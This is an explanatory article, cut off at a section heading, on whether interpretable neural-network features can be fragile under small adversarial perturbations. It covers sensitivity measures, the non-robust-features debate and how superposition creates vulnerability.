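# Whether an interpretable feature can be fragile, and what fragility means for explanations

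## What it means to call a feature interpretable or fragile

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training, rather than the designers, determines what each unit responds to, and interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. Their basic object of study is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents in its internal activity. Some features match a description that people can state and check, but some of those still respond very differently when the input changes by an amount too small to see.

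Suppose an image classifier has a unit that fires on almost every photograph of a dog and hardly ever on anything else, so researchers label it a dog detector. Then someone alters a photograph of a pressure gauge so slightly that it looks unchanged, and the unit fires as it would for a dog. The label may have been wrong from the start, with the unit responding to something else that usually appears with dogs. Or the label may be right but the unit unreliable, much as a smoke alarm that steam sets off is still a smoke alarm.

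Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) reported a real case similar to the invented gauge in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They made 500,000 altered images, each designed to push image classifiers towards a chosen wrong answer, and identified the ones that activated each neuron most. One neuron in the classifier VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the altered images, it fired for many kinds of objects, most of which the classifier now took for birds, but not for pictures that actually contained birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons do not truly detect objects. A milder reading is that the neuron is still related to the network's answer "bird", because it becomes more active when the classifier is pushed towards that answer. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes the same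 pattern in a classifier of cats, dogs and birds. When an attack changes the answer from cat to dog, the neurons important to the dog class become more active and those important to the cat class become less active.

### Neurons, directions, latents and probes

The simplest place to look for a feature is a single neuron, which outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) presents a tool for watching neurons while a user alters a scene. The paper shows neurons that respond to edges in the early layers of image classifiers and neurons that respond to dog heads or car windows in later layers.

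Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, however, and this has led researchers to look at directions. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons are a list of *d* numbers, which is to say a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space amounts to a recipe: multiply each neuron's activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the usual working assumption as

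h(x) ≈ a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + a_M(x)·v_M

where h(x) is the layer's activity on input x, each v is the direction of one feature, and each a(x) is how strongly that feature is present. M can be larger than *d*, in which case the directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies it to any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. This makes every feature interpretable by definition and leaves no word for a property that a network represents but people cannot name. Networks use such properties, so a wider sense that includes both kinds is more useful for asking how interpretability and fragility relate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a still wider definition of what a researcher may try to explain, which includes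 any function that assigns a single number to each input. Measuring fragility requires only such a function, which gives a response r(x) for every input x.

Nobody supplies the list of feature directions, so researchers have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first network. Its encoder computes a large number of units, called latents, by the rule

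fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

that is, a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's activity. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The penalty means that only a few latents can be active at once, and the hope is that each of them will carry one meaning.

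Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the account they gave was approximate. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

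To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a text is in French, and collects examples with and without it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to tell the examples apart using the network's activations. The property is therefore named before training, rather than afterwards as with a sparse autoencoder's features. A linear probe is also a direction in activation space.

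### How a feature earns its label

The most common evidence for a label is the set of inputs that activate the feature most strongly. For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues show passages from the 20 texts that activate it most. For one latent, these passages all refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes the label easy to choose. Dong and colleagues similarly used the top 1% of photographs (500) for each neuron.

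Strong examples reveal little about weaker responses, so a label also needs a test of selectivity. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish that when the feature is active, the concept is reliably present. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the texts on which a latent fired from 0, for a description irrelevant to the text, to 3, for a feature that cleanly identifies the text. They chose the first four features they examined for their straightforward interpretations, and they say these four features do not represent the whole collection. The requirement does not cover how often a feature is active when the concept is present, so a latent that fired on one mention of the bridge in a thousand and on nothing else would pass, despite being a poor bridge detector. The dog unit in the invented case is a better detector because it also fires on almost every dog.

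The remaining test is intervention, in which researchers raise or suppress the feature's activity by hand and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Templeton and colleagues make this their second requirement, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes it part of what to expect of a feature that supposedly represents a concept. The test rules out features that accompany a concept but play no part in what the network does with it. But an intervention begins after the feature has become active, so it gives evidence about the effects of that activity and hardly any about what can trigger it.

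All of these tests rely on ordinary inputs. The strongest examples come from a dataset, the selectivity score averages over a sample of one, and interventions start from normal prompts or pictures. A gauge image altered in exactly the right way will not be in the dataset, and if it were, one image among a million would barely move an average. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same criticism of the standard evaluations of sparse autoencoders. Those evaluations measure how well the latents rebuild the activations, how sparse they are and how readily people can interpret them, but not how they behave when the input is perturbed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see a similar gap in training. They suggest that ordinary training keeps the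 false activation of features low on average over the data but does nothing to keep the maximum low. They offer this as an intuition, not a derivation, but it explains why a feature can pass every test based on averages and still fail badly on nearby inputs.

### The worst input nearby

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a response as much as possible. The search for one usually follows the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the response would rise if that pixel were slightly brighter. Each step shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the response the desired way, then reduces the total change if necessary to keep it within the permitted size, called the perturbation budget, ε. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while an L-infinity budget limits the change to any single pixel value.

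The target of the search is often the classifier's final answer, but it need not be. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the predicted label as it was and changed the explanation that standard methods gave for it. For the fragility of a feature, the target is the feature's own response. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, needed a measure that would serve both for network units and for neurons that they recorded in monkeys, and defined adversarial sensitivity as

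s(x, ε) = the maximum of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| over all changes δ within the budget ε.

They average this over many images x to get s(ε), and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the unit's responses to ordinary images:

s̃(ε) = s(ε) / σ.

A normalised value of 0.1 means that even the worst small change moves the response by only a tenth of its normal spread. A value several times greater than 1 means that a small change can move the response from a level typical of gauges to one typical of dogs. Guo and colleagues found that small changes moved the response of the average unit in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by more than ten times its normal spread.

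In practice nobody knows the true maximum. A search returns the largest change it has found, so every measured value is a lower bound. Guo and colleagues took the best of 100 searches per unit to get close to the maximum. Evidence of fragility is stronger than evidence of robustness, because one successful attack proves that a unit is fragile, but a unit that has withstood every attack so far may have been tested only with weak ones.

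A linear example shows why the worst change can be so much worse than a typical one. A readout multiplies each pixel of a 10,000-pixel grey image by a weight of 0.01 and adds the products. If every pixel changes by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, each one moves the readout by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.0.

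The two perturbations have the same L2 size and change each pixel by the same magnitude, yet one has a hundred times the effect of the other. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little, because the effect of the aligned change is a hundred standard deviations from the average effect of noise. For any linear readout, the largest possible change under an L2 limit of ε is ε times the length of the weight vector (the square root of the summed squared weights), which here is 1 × 1 = 1.0.

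Whether 1.0 is a large change depends on σ. With every weight at +0.01, the readout is 100 times the average brightness of the image. If average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, then σ is 10 and the normalised sensitivity is 0.1, which is too low to call fragile. If a random half of the weights are made negative, an attacker can still move the readout by 1.0, by darkening the pixels with negative weights and brightening the rest. But in ordinary photographs the positive and negative terms largely cancel. If single pixels vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, σ is roughly 0.25 and the normalised sensitivity is about 4. A readout is therefore fragile when its weights pick out a pattern that ordinary inputs contain only faintly. Real networks are not linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply.

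### What a budget looks like to a person

Fragility is only interesting if the change leaves the described content in place, so it matters how much a given budget alters a picture. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If an L2 budget of ε is spread evenly, each value changes by ε/√150,528, or about ε/388. Multiplying by 255 converts this to the grey levels of an ordinary image file.

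| L2 budget | Root-mean-square change per colour value | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 grey levels | No |
| 2.5 | 1.6 grey levels | Mostly not |
| 10 | 6.6 grey levels | Probably, if looking for it |
| 30 | 20 grey levels | Yes |

The top row is based on a direct test. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images for a tenth of a second each and asked whether the two were identical. At a budget of 1, 51% of the answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing. They also describe budgets between 21.4 and 43, a range that covers the bottom row, as clearly visible.

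The middle rows are inferred from a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), in which 330 people looked at photographs of birds at this resolution and were asked which had been tampered with. People did poorly when no colour value had changed by more than 1 or 2 grey levels, but they spotted most of the altered images when the maximum change was 4 levels and over 80% when it was 8. Changing every value by exactly 2 levels gives an L2 size of about 3, while changes of 4 and 8 levels give about 6 and 12. People would therefore tend to miss changes with an L2 size of 2.5 and notice those with a size of 10.

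These figures assume that the change is spread evenly over the image, but an attacker may concentrate it in a few pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, so a perturbation of size 10 could also be a white patch of nearly 6 by 6 pixels on a black background, which is easy to see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared measures of this type with what people detect and found that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives fit human perception. The table is a rough guide to perturbations that look like faint noise.

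Noticing a change in a picture is also different from seeing something else in it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimate that random changes up to a budget of 30 don't alter people's judgement of what an image shows. But when they chose the changes with the help of a network trained to resist attack, about 90% of people's answers at that budget no longer named the original category. If a dog detector fires on a picture of a gauge altered that much, the detector may not be at fault, because people might see a dog there too. That explanation is much less plausible at a budget of 1 or 2.5.

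For language models, the small change is usually a swapped word or a paraphrase, since words can't be altered by tiny amounts as pixels can. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how much the sets of active features before and after such changes overlap. In the worst-affected layer, changes that the paper grades as minor cut the overlap by 73%. The paper notes that part of this drop may be legitimate, since the underlying model can itself behave differently on the altered sentence.

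### Interpretable and fragile are separate properties

A feature's interpretability depends on how well a description matches its responses on ordinary inputs, and its fragility depends on the largest change in its response that a small change to an input can cause. Some features are both interpretable and fragile, some are only one of these, and some are neither.

The bird-head neuron in VGG-16 is interpretable and fragile: five hundred photographs support its label, and slight alterations defeat it in both directions.

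The best examples of features that are both interpretable and robust come from networks given adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs. Dong and colleagues retrained their classifiers this way, adding a penalty for any difference between a layer's activity for an image and for its altered version. Afterwards, the altered images that most excited a neuron showed much the same content as the unaltered ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) gives a more striking demonstration, in which a search alters a randomly chosen photograph to excite one labelled neuron, and an additional feature appears in the picture. Robustness is a matter of degree in these cases. The retrained VGG-16 classified 46% of the altered images correctly, up from 0.3% before retraining.

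A feature can also be fragile without meaning anything to people. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if a tiny perturbation can make it indicate a different class. Such features help a classifier sort medical scans, but they generally look like noise when researchers isolate them in an image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) found that features of this kind alone are enough to train a good classifier of ordinary images, so training a network for accuracy encourages it to use them.

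Robust features that people cannot interpret are easy to construct but the hardest to document. A readout that adds up the brightness of a dozen large blocks, scattered arbitrarily over the image, would hardly change under small perturbations, and nobody would have a name for what it measures. The nearest evidence from trained networks is in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, which generated images that differ greatly at some stage of a network's processing but leave the response under study unchanged. With adversarially trained networks, people became much worse at recognising these images when the differences were in the deep layers. This finding concerns the representations of whole layers, so it does not show how many single features in such a network are both robust and uninterpretable.

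## Brittle patterns in the data that networks learn to use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT, argues that an invisible change to a photograph can reverse a classifier's answer because the classifier relies on faint patterns that people overlook. These patterns really do go with one class of object more than another. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct answers, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over them. An attacker who alters the patterns is changing evidence that helps the network classify ordinary images. If this account is right, a fragile feature can track something real, and its fragility need not come from too few training examples or erratic behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

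### Usefulness and robust usefulness

The paper states its definitions for a classifier with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature f is again any numerical response to the input, shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E stands for the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the feature predicts the class. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful if

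E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where the minimum runs over all changes δ within the budget. Here an attacker pushes the feature as far as possible against the correct label on every image, and the feature must still side with the label on average. A useful feature that fails this test is a useful, non-robust feature.

These definitions concern prediction of a class, whereas adversarial sensitivity concerns any change in a response. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out how robust usefulness breaks down for a linear feature. Under an L2 budget,

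robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / σ

where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector. The subtracted term is the normalised adversarial sensitivity. Usefulness cannot exceed 1, so a linear feature with a sensitivity above 1 is bound to be non-robust. But a feature with a usefulness of only 0.05 already counts as non-robust at a sensitivity of 0.1, when its response has hardly moved.

A pattern can be both useful and non-robust if it consists of small differences across many pixels. In the earlier readout of a 10,000-pixel image, half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. Suppose cat photographs are brighter than average by 0.005 where the weight is positive and darker by 0.005 where it is negative, and dog photographs are the reverse. If pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a single pixel identifies the animal barely better than chance. The whole readout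 averages +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. But shifting every pixel by 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, in the direction that favours the other animal reverses these averages, and the readout is then wrong about 98% of the time.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the patterns were the only good guide to the right answer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, for which they grouped larger photographs into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". The procedure had five steps:

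1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and search for a small perturbation that makes the network answer with that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A dog that the network now takes for a cat still looks like a dog, but its label is "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.
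5. Test the new network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The L2 budgets were 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which both come to about 2 grey levels per colour value. The images look unchanged to a person, so the labels look wrong. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing useful about real photographs and would score at chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for Restricted ImageNet.

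When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and 87.9% of those from Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%. In a harder version, the altered images in each class were labeled as the next class in the list, so all the altered dogs were labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible content would then consistently classify real dogs as frogs. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, and it gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

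As a check, the group made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which largely ignores brittle patterns. The CIFAR-10 result for shifted labels then reversed, with 5.8% of answers matching the correct label and 65.5% matching the shifted one.

The main result has held up in later work. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target experiment on five kinds of medical image, and all five scores were well above chance. The same study shows that these patterns can also fail without an attacker. On one dataset, blurring, noise and similar corruptions reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 89% to 25% and an adversarially trained one's from 76% to 46%.

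On this account, a perturbation made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

### Filtering the brittle patterns out

If brittle patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them using an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same activity in that network's last hidden layer as the original. They gave the altered photograph the original's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated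 the procedure using an ordinarily trained network to make the images.

| How the network was trained (CIFAR-10) | Clean images | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
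| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images gave the network some robustness, so the data must play a part. But the network remained far less robust than an adversarially trained one, and the benefit nearly vanishes under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues allowed a change of 8 grey levels in each colour value, a network trained on such a "robust" dataset kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They then used the network trained on the "robust" dataset to rebuild the images again, and the results resembled those from an ordinary network. Their network had apparently gone back to using brittle patterns, which means the filtering had not removed them.

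### Incomprehensible by finding or by definition

The paper's abstract describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The formal definition doesn't mention people, so incomprehensibility has to be inferred from brittleness. People still see a dog in the altered picture, so they can't be using the feature that the perturbation reversed to recognise dogs. This inference depends on a perturbation budget too small for people to notice, and it concerns what people perceive rather than what they could describe. The invented cat-and-dog readout, for example, is invisible in any single photograph, but a sentence can describe it completely. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such features because of limited visual acuity, or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

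The relabelling experiment showed that a network can learn to classify from images whose visible content is uninformative or misleading, but it did not test whether people could interpret the features. The medical study goes further and describes non-robust features as "not human interpretable". If that were part of the definition, no feature could be both interpretable and fragile, and the bird-head neuron in VGG-16 would not count as a non-robust feature.

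There is also direct evidence that some perturbations that look like noise contain features people can recognise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 270 networks using the same photograph and averaged the perturbations. The average often showed a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only these averages, with the contrast adjusted, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, against 5% for guessing. However, the attacks in this test aimed at any wrong answer and mostly worked by weakening the object already in the picture. The relabelling experiment used attacks towards a chosen class, and Menn and colleagues found subtler effects for attacks of that kind. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, but when the two classes were very different,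 the perturbations from different networks tended to cancel out.

Brittle patterns can predict an image's label, but they seem to carry little other information about the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with methods that need no labels, such as learning to match two altered copies of one image. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training on images containing only non-robust features gave 7% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, compared with 78% for robust features. When the networks learned from labels, the figures were much closer, at 65% and 88%.

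### Objections and the authors' answers

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with the authors' replies. In one, Goh described two ways to construct a useful, non-robust feature. The first is to add up many readouts that are individually weak and brittle, as in the cat-and-dog example. Goh considered this closest to what the authors had in mind. The second is to contaminate a good feature with a meaningless one.

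Suppose a linear dog detector with a usefulness of 0.8 and a normalised sensitivity of 0.1 is contaminated with an unrelated readout that has no usefulness and a sensitivity of 4. The readout supplies a tenth of the mixture's variance. The mixture has a usefulness of about 0.76, so it detects dogs in ordinary photographs nearly as well as the original. Its sensitivity is about 1.3, so an attacker can turn it against the correct label. Under the paper's definition, it is a useful, non-robust feature, although everything useful in it is robust. Goh regarded this as a flaw in the definition.

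Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that they could not have produced the experimental result. An attack on a contaminated dog detector flips only the meaningless part. The robust part still indicates a dog, so the new network, trained on shifted labels, would learn to associate it with "frog" and fail on real photographs. This is a good reason to think contamination does not explain the 43.7%, but it isn't evidence that networks are free of contaminated features.

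Another worry is that the perturbations carry traces of ordinary, robust features, such as a slightly more cat-like outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. In the version with random targets, it scored 23.5% on clean photographs, compared with 63.3% for the full network. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since a more flexible classifier might have found more. In the version with shifted labels, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the accuracy there. The original authors replied that they had designed the shifted version to address this problem. The lower scores from that version, 43.7% and 64.4%, are therefore the best support for their case.

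Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks exploit no pattern in the data. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting points. Under an L2 budget, these attacks fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network classified 2.8% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the shifted label for 70.8%. It had learned from the visible content because the perturbations gave it nothing to learn from.

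Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claimed that fixing bugs will not make a network robust as long as it also relies on brittle patterns in the data. The two positions are compatible, and Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how often successful attacks are due to bugs and how often to brittle patterns. They checked whether attacks on one network also affected four others of the same design. When each colour value could change by only 1 grey level,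 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks, which suggests bugs. That share fell to 0.2% when the limit was 8 levels.

Nakkiran's sharpest criticism was that the definition is vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs very close to the data. We can therefore learn nothing about the photographs from the existence of non-robust features in this sense. This objection does not apply to the relabelling experiment, which shows that perturbations help a new network classify real images. But the criticism matters for interpretability, because two features that agree on all ordinary inputs will receive the same label.

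### Small pieces of patterns that people can read

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger, readable patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a piece predicts the class well, but an attacker can add or erase it with a small change. Springer and colleagues describe these features as entangled with robust ones. Other non-robust features might respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object as people see it.

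To test the idea, they trained networks on relabelled images, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then tested these networks on photographs rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. Only robust features should be informative in these photographs, so a network that had learned separate artefacts would score no better than chance.

| Test images rebuilt from robust networks | Trained with random labels | Trained with shifted labels | Chance |
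|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21–23% | 11–14% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 (nine classes) | 24–31% | 22–24% | 11% |

Leakage of robust features could account for some of the accuracy after training with random labels, so the column for shifted labels is the stricter test. Without entanglement, those scores should fall below chance, because any robust feature the network had learned would point to the wrong class. The scores are about twice chance on ImageNet-9 but only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10. The argument also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate artefacts. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images return to brittle patterns. Entanglement predicts this result, but artefacts that survived the rebuilding could also explain it. Noses and whiskers are only illustrations, because the experiment measured the accuracy of whole networks and did not identify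 what any single unit responds to.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give some further reason to think that the effect of brittle detail depends on its surroundings. They examined the 4.3% of ImageNet validation photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and a robust one got right. After they removed fine detail from these photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Any change would probably have corrected some, because the network had originally misclassified them all. When they transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, the same wrong answer appeared in only 0.17% of cases. Detail that worked regardless of its surroundings might be expected to cause the same error more often. But both networks had classified the receiving photographs correctly, so strong evidence for the right class may have outweighed the transplanted detail.

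If Springer and colleagues are right, a feature can be both interpretable and fragile. A unit that responds to the texture of dogs' noses would fire on most photographs of dogs' faces, and the images that activate it most would all show dogs. A faint trace of the same texture on a pressure gauge could also activate it. The label "dog" would be a good summary of when the unit fires on ordinary photographs, but it would overstate what the unit detects, which is only the nose texture.

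### What the data cannot explain about a labelled feature

The idea that networks learn brittle patterns from data explains why they have fragile features, but it is less informative about a particular feature that already has a good label. The bird-head neuron may respond to a small piece of a bird's head, or it may be a good bird-head detector whose response is also affected by something meaningless. It may also match a true detector on all ordinary photographs and differ from it only on altered ones. The same five hundred photographs would support the label in each case, and the relabelling experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only how well a whole classifier performs. The definitions also don't help with a language model's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge unless someone first chooses a class for it to predict.

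Contamination, a meaningless addition to a good detector, is especially hard to explain from the data because it doesn't improve the network's answers. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, which lets features pick up some of one another's activity.

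## How overlap between features makes a clear feature respond to unrelated changes

Overlap between feature directions in superposition lets a network represent additional features that improve its answers. This may be why the overlap persists through training, even though it doesn't help any single feature. For example, a dog detector doesn't get better at detecting dogs by responding faintly to brickwork.

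### The readout equation

Assume again that a layer's activity h is a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each scaled by its feature's strength aᵢ, and let every direction have length 1. A later layer can measure feature j by reading h along vⱼ. Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for two directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

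Suppose feature j stands for dogs and its label is correct, so that aⱼ is above zero only when the picture contains a dog. The readout can still be high for a picture without a dog if enough overlapping features are active. The label describes aⱼ, but later layers respond to the readout, which is also what a researcher gets by measuring activity along feature j's direction.

Networks can suppress small amounts of interference by learning a negative bias. With a bias of −0.3, the response becomes ReLU(vⱼ · h − 0.3), which is zero for any readout below 0.3. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the bias also shrinks genuine values. A dog feature at full strength, with a readout of 1, now produces a response of 0.7.

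### Many small pushes in the same direction

The bias works on ordinary inputs because features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the dog feature by 0.05. If three of them are fully on in a photograph, they add 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to the readout, which the bias blocks. At least seven would have to be fully on at once to exceed 0.3. If each is on in 1% of photographs, independently of the rest, that happens in about one photograph in 14,000.

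An attacker can instead turn on all 100 features at a strength of 0.1 each. Together they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the dog detector's input, so it responds at 0.2 even though there is no dog. Measured over the features, this change has an L2 size of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same as turning one feature fully on. Turning one unrelated feature fully on would have contributed only 0.05.

If N features share the budget equally, they contribute 0.05 × √N, which exceeds 0.3 once N is above 36. The square root appears for the same reason as in the 10,000-pixel readout. The attack would still work if the overlaps had mixed signs. If half of them were −0.05, the attacker could use the other 50 features at a strength of 0.14 each and still contribute 0.35.

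Sparsity therefore offers no protection, because an attacker can combine features that don't normally occur together, and a bias that blocks the usual amount of interference is too small to block the worst case. Gorton and Lewis add that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

The example measures the size of the change in features rather than pixels. To attack a photograph this way, someone would have to find a faint pattern of pixels that slightly changes many features at once, and the size of that pattern depends on the layers between the pixels and the features.

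### Changing the overlap in toy models

In toy models the two measures of size are the same, because the inputs are the features. These models, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, are small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. The group could read every feature direction from the weights, so they could calculate the most damaging change directly. Shi and colleagues recount that changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed.

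Gorton and Lewis extended this work with models that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present in from 10% to 100% of inputs. When features were rarer, models packed more of them into each dimension and were generally more vulnerable to attack. With the attack devised by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

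Vulnerability dipped, however, when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that an overlap of −1 is large but mostly harmless, because turning on one feature makes the other's readout negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Vulnerability thus depends on the sign and arrangement of the overlaps as well as their size.

Sparsity controls superposition only indirectly, and changing it also changes the inputs that the models face. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in inputs should have made the models with rarer features look more robust, but they found those models less robust. They also tested whether making models more robust reduces superposition, by training them on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs without changing the sparsity. These models became more robust and packed fewer features into each dimension. In the two models that they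 compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) reproduced this second result and connected it to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose values were 30 times smaller. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, including two at which an ordinarily trained model kept all 100. A model needs less overlap when it has fewer features to store.

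The design made this outcome likely, because an attack of a given size swamps a weak feature more easily than a strong one, and failing to rebuild a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much to the squared error as failing to rebuild a strong one. But in an image classifier, a faint pattern can contribute a lot to the right answer, so dropping it may reduce accuracy.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

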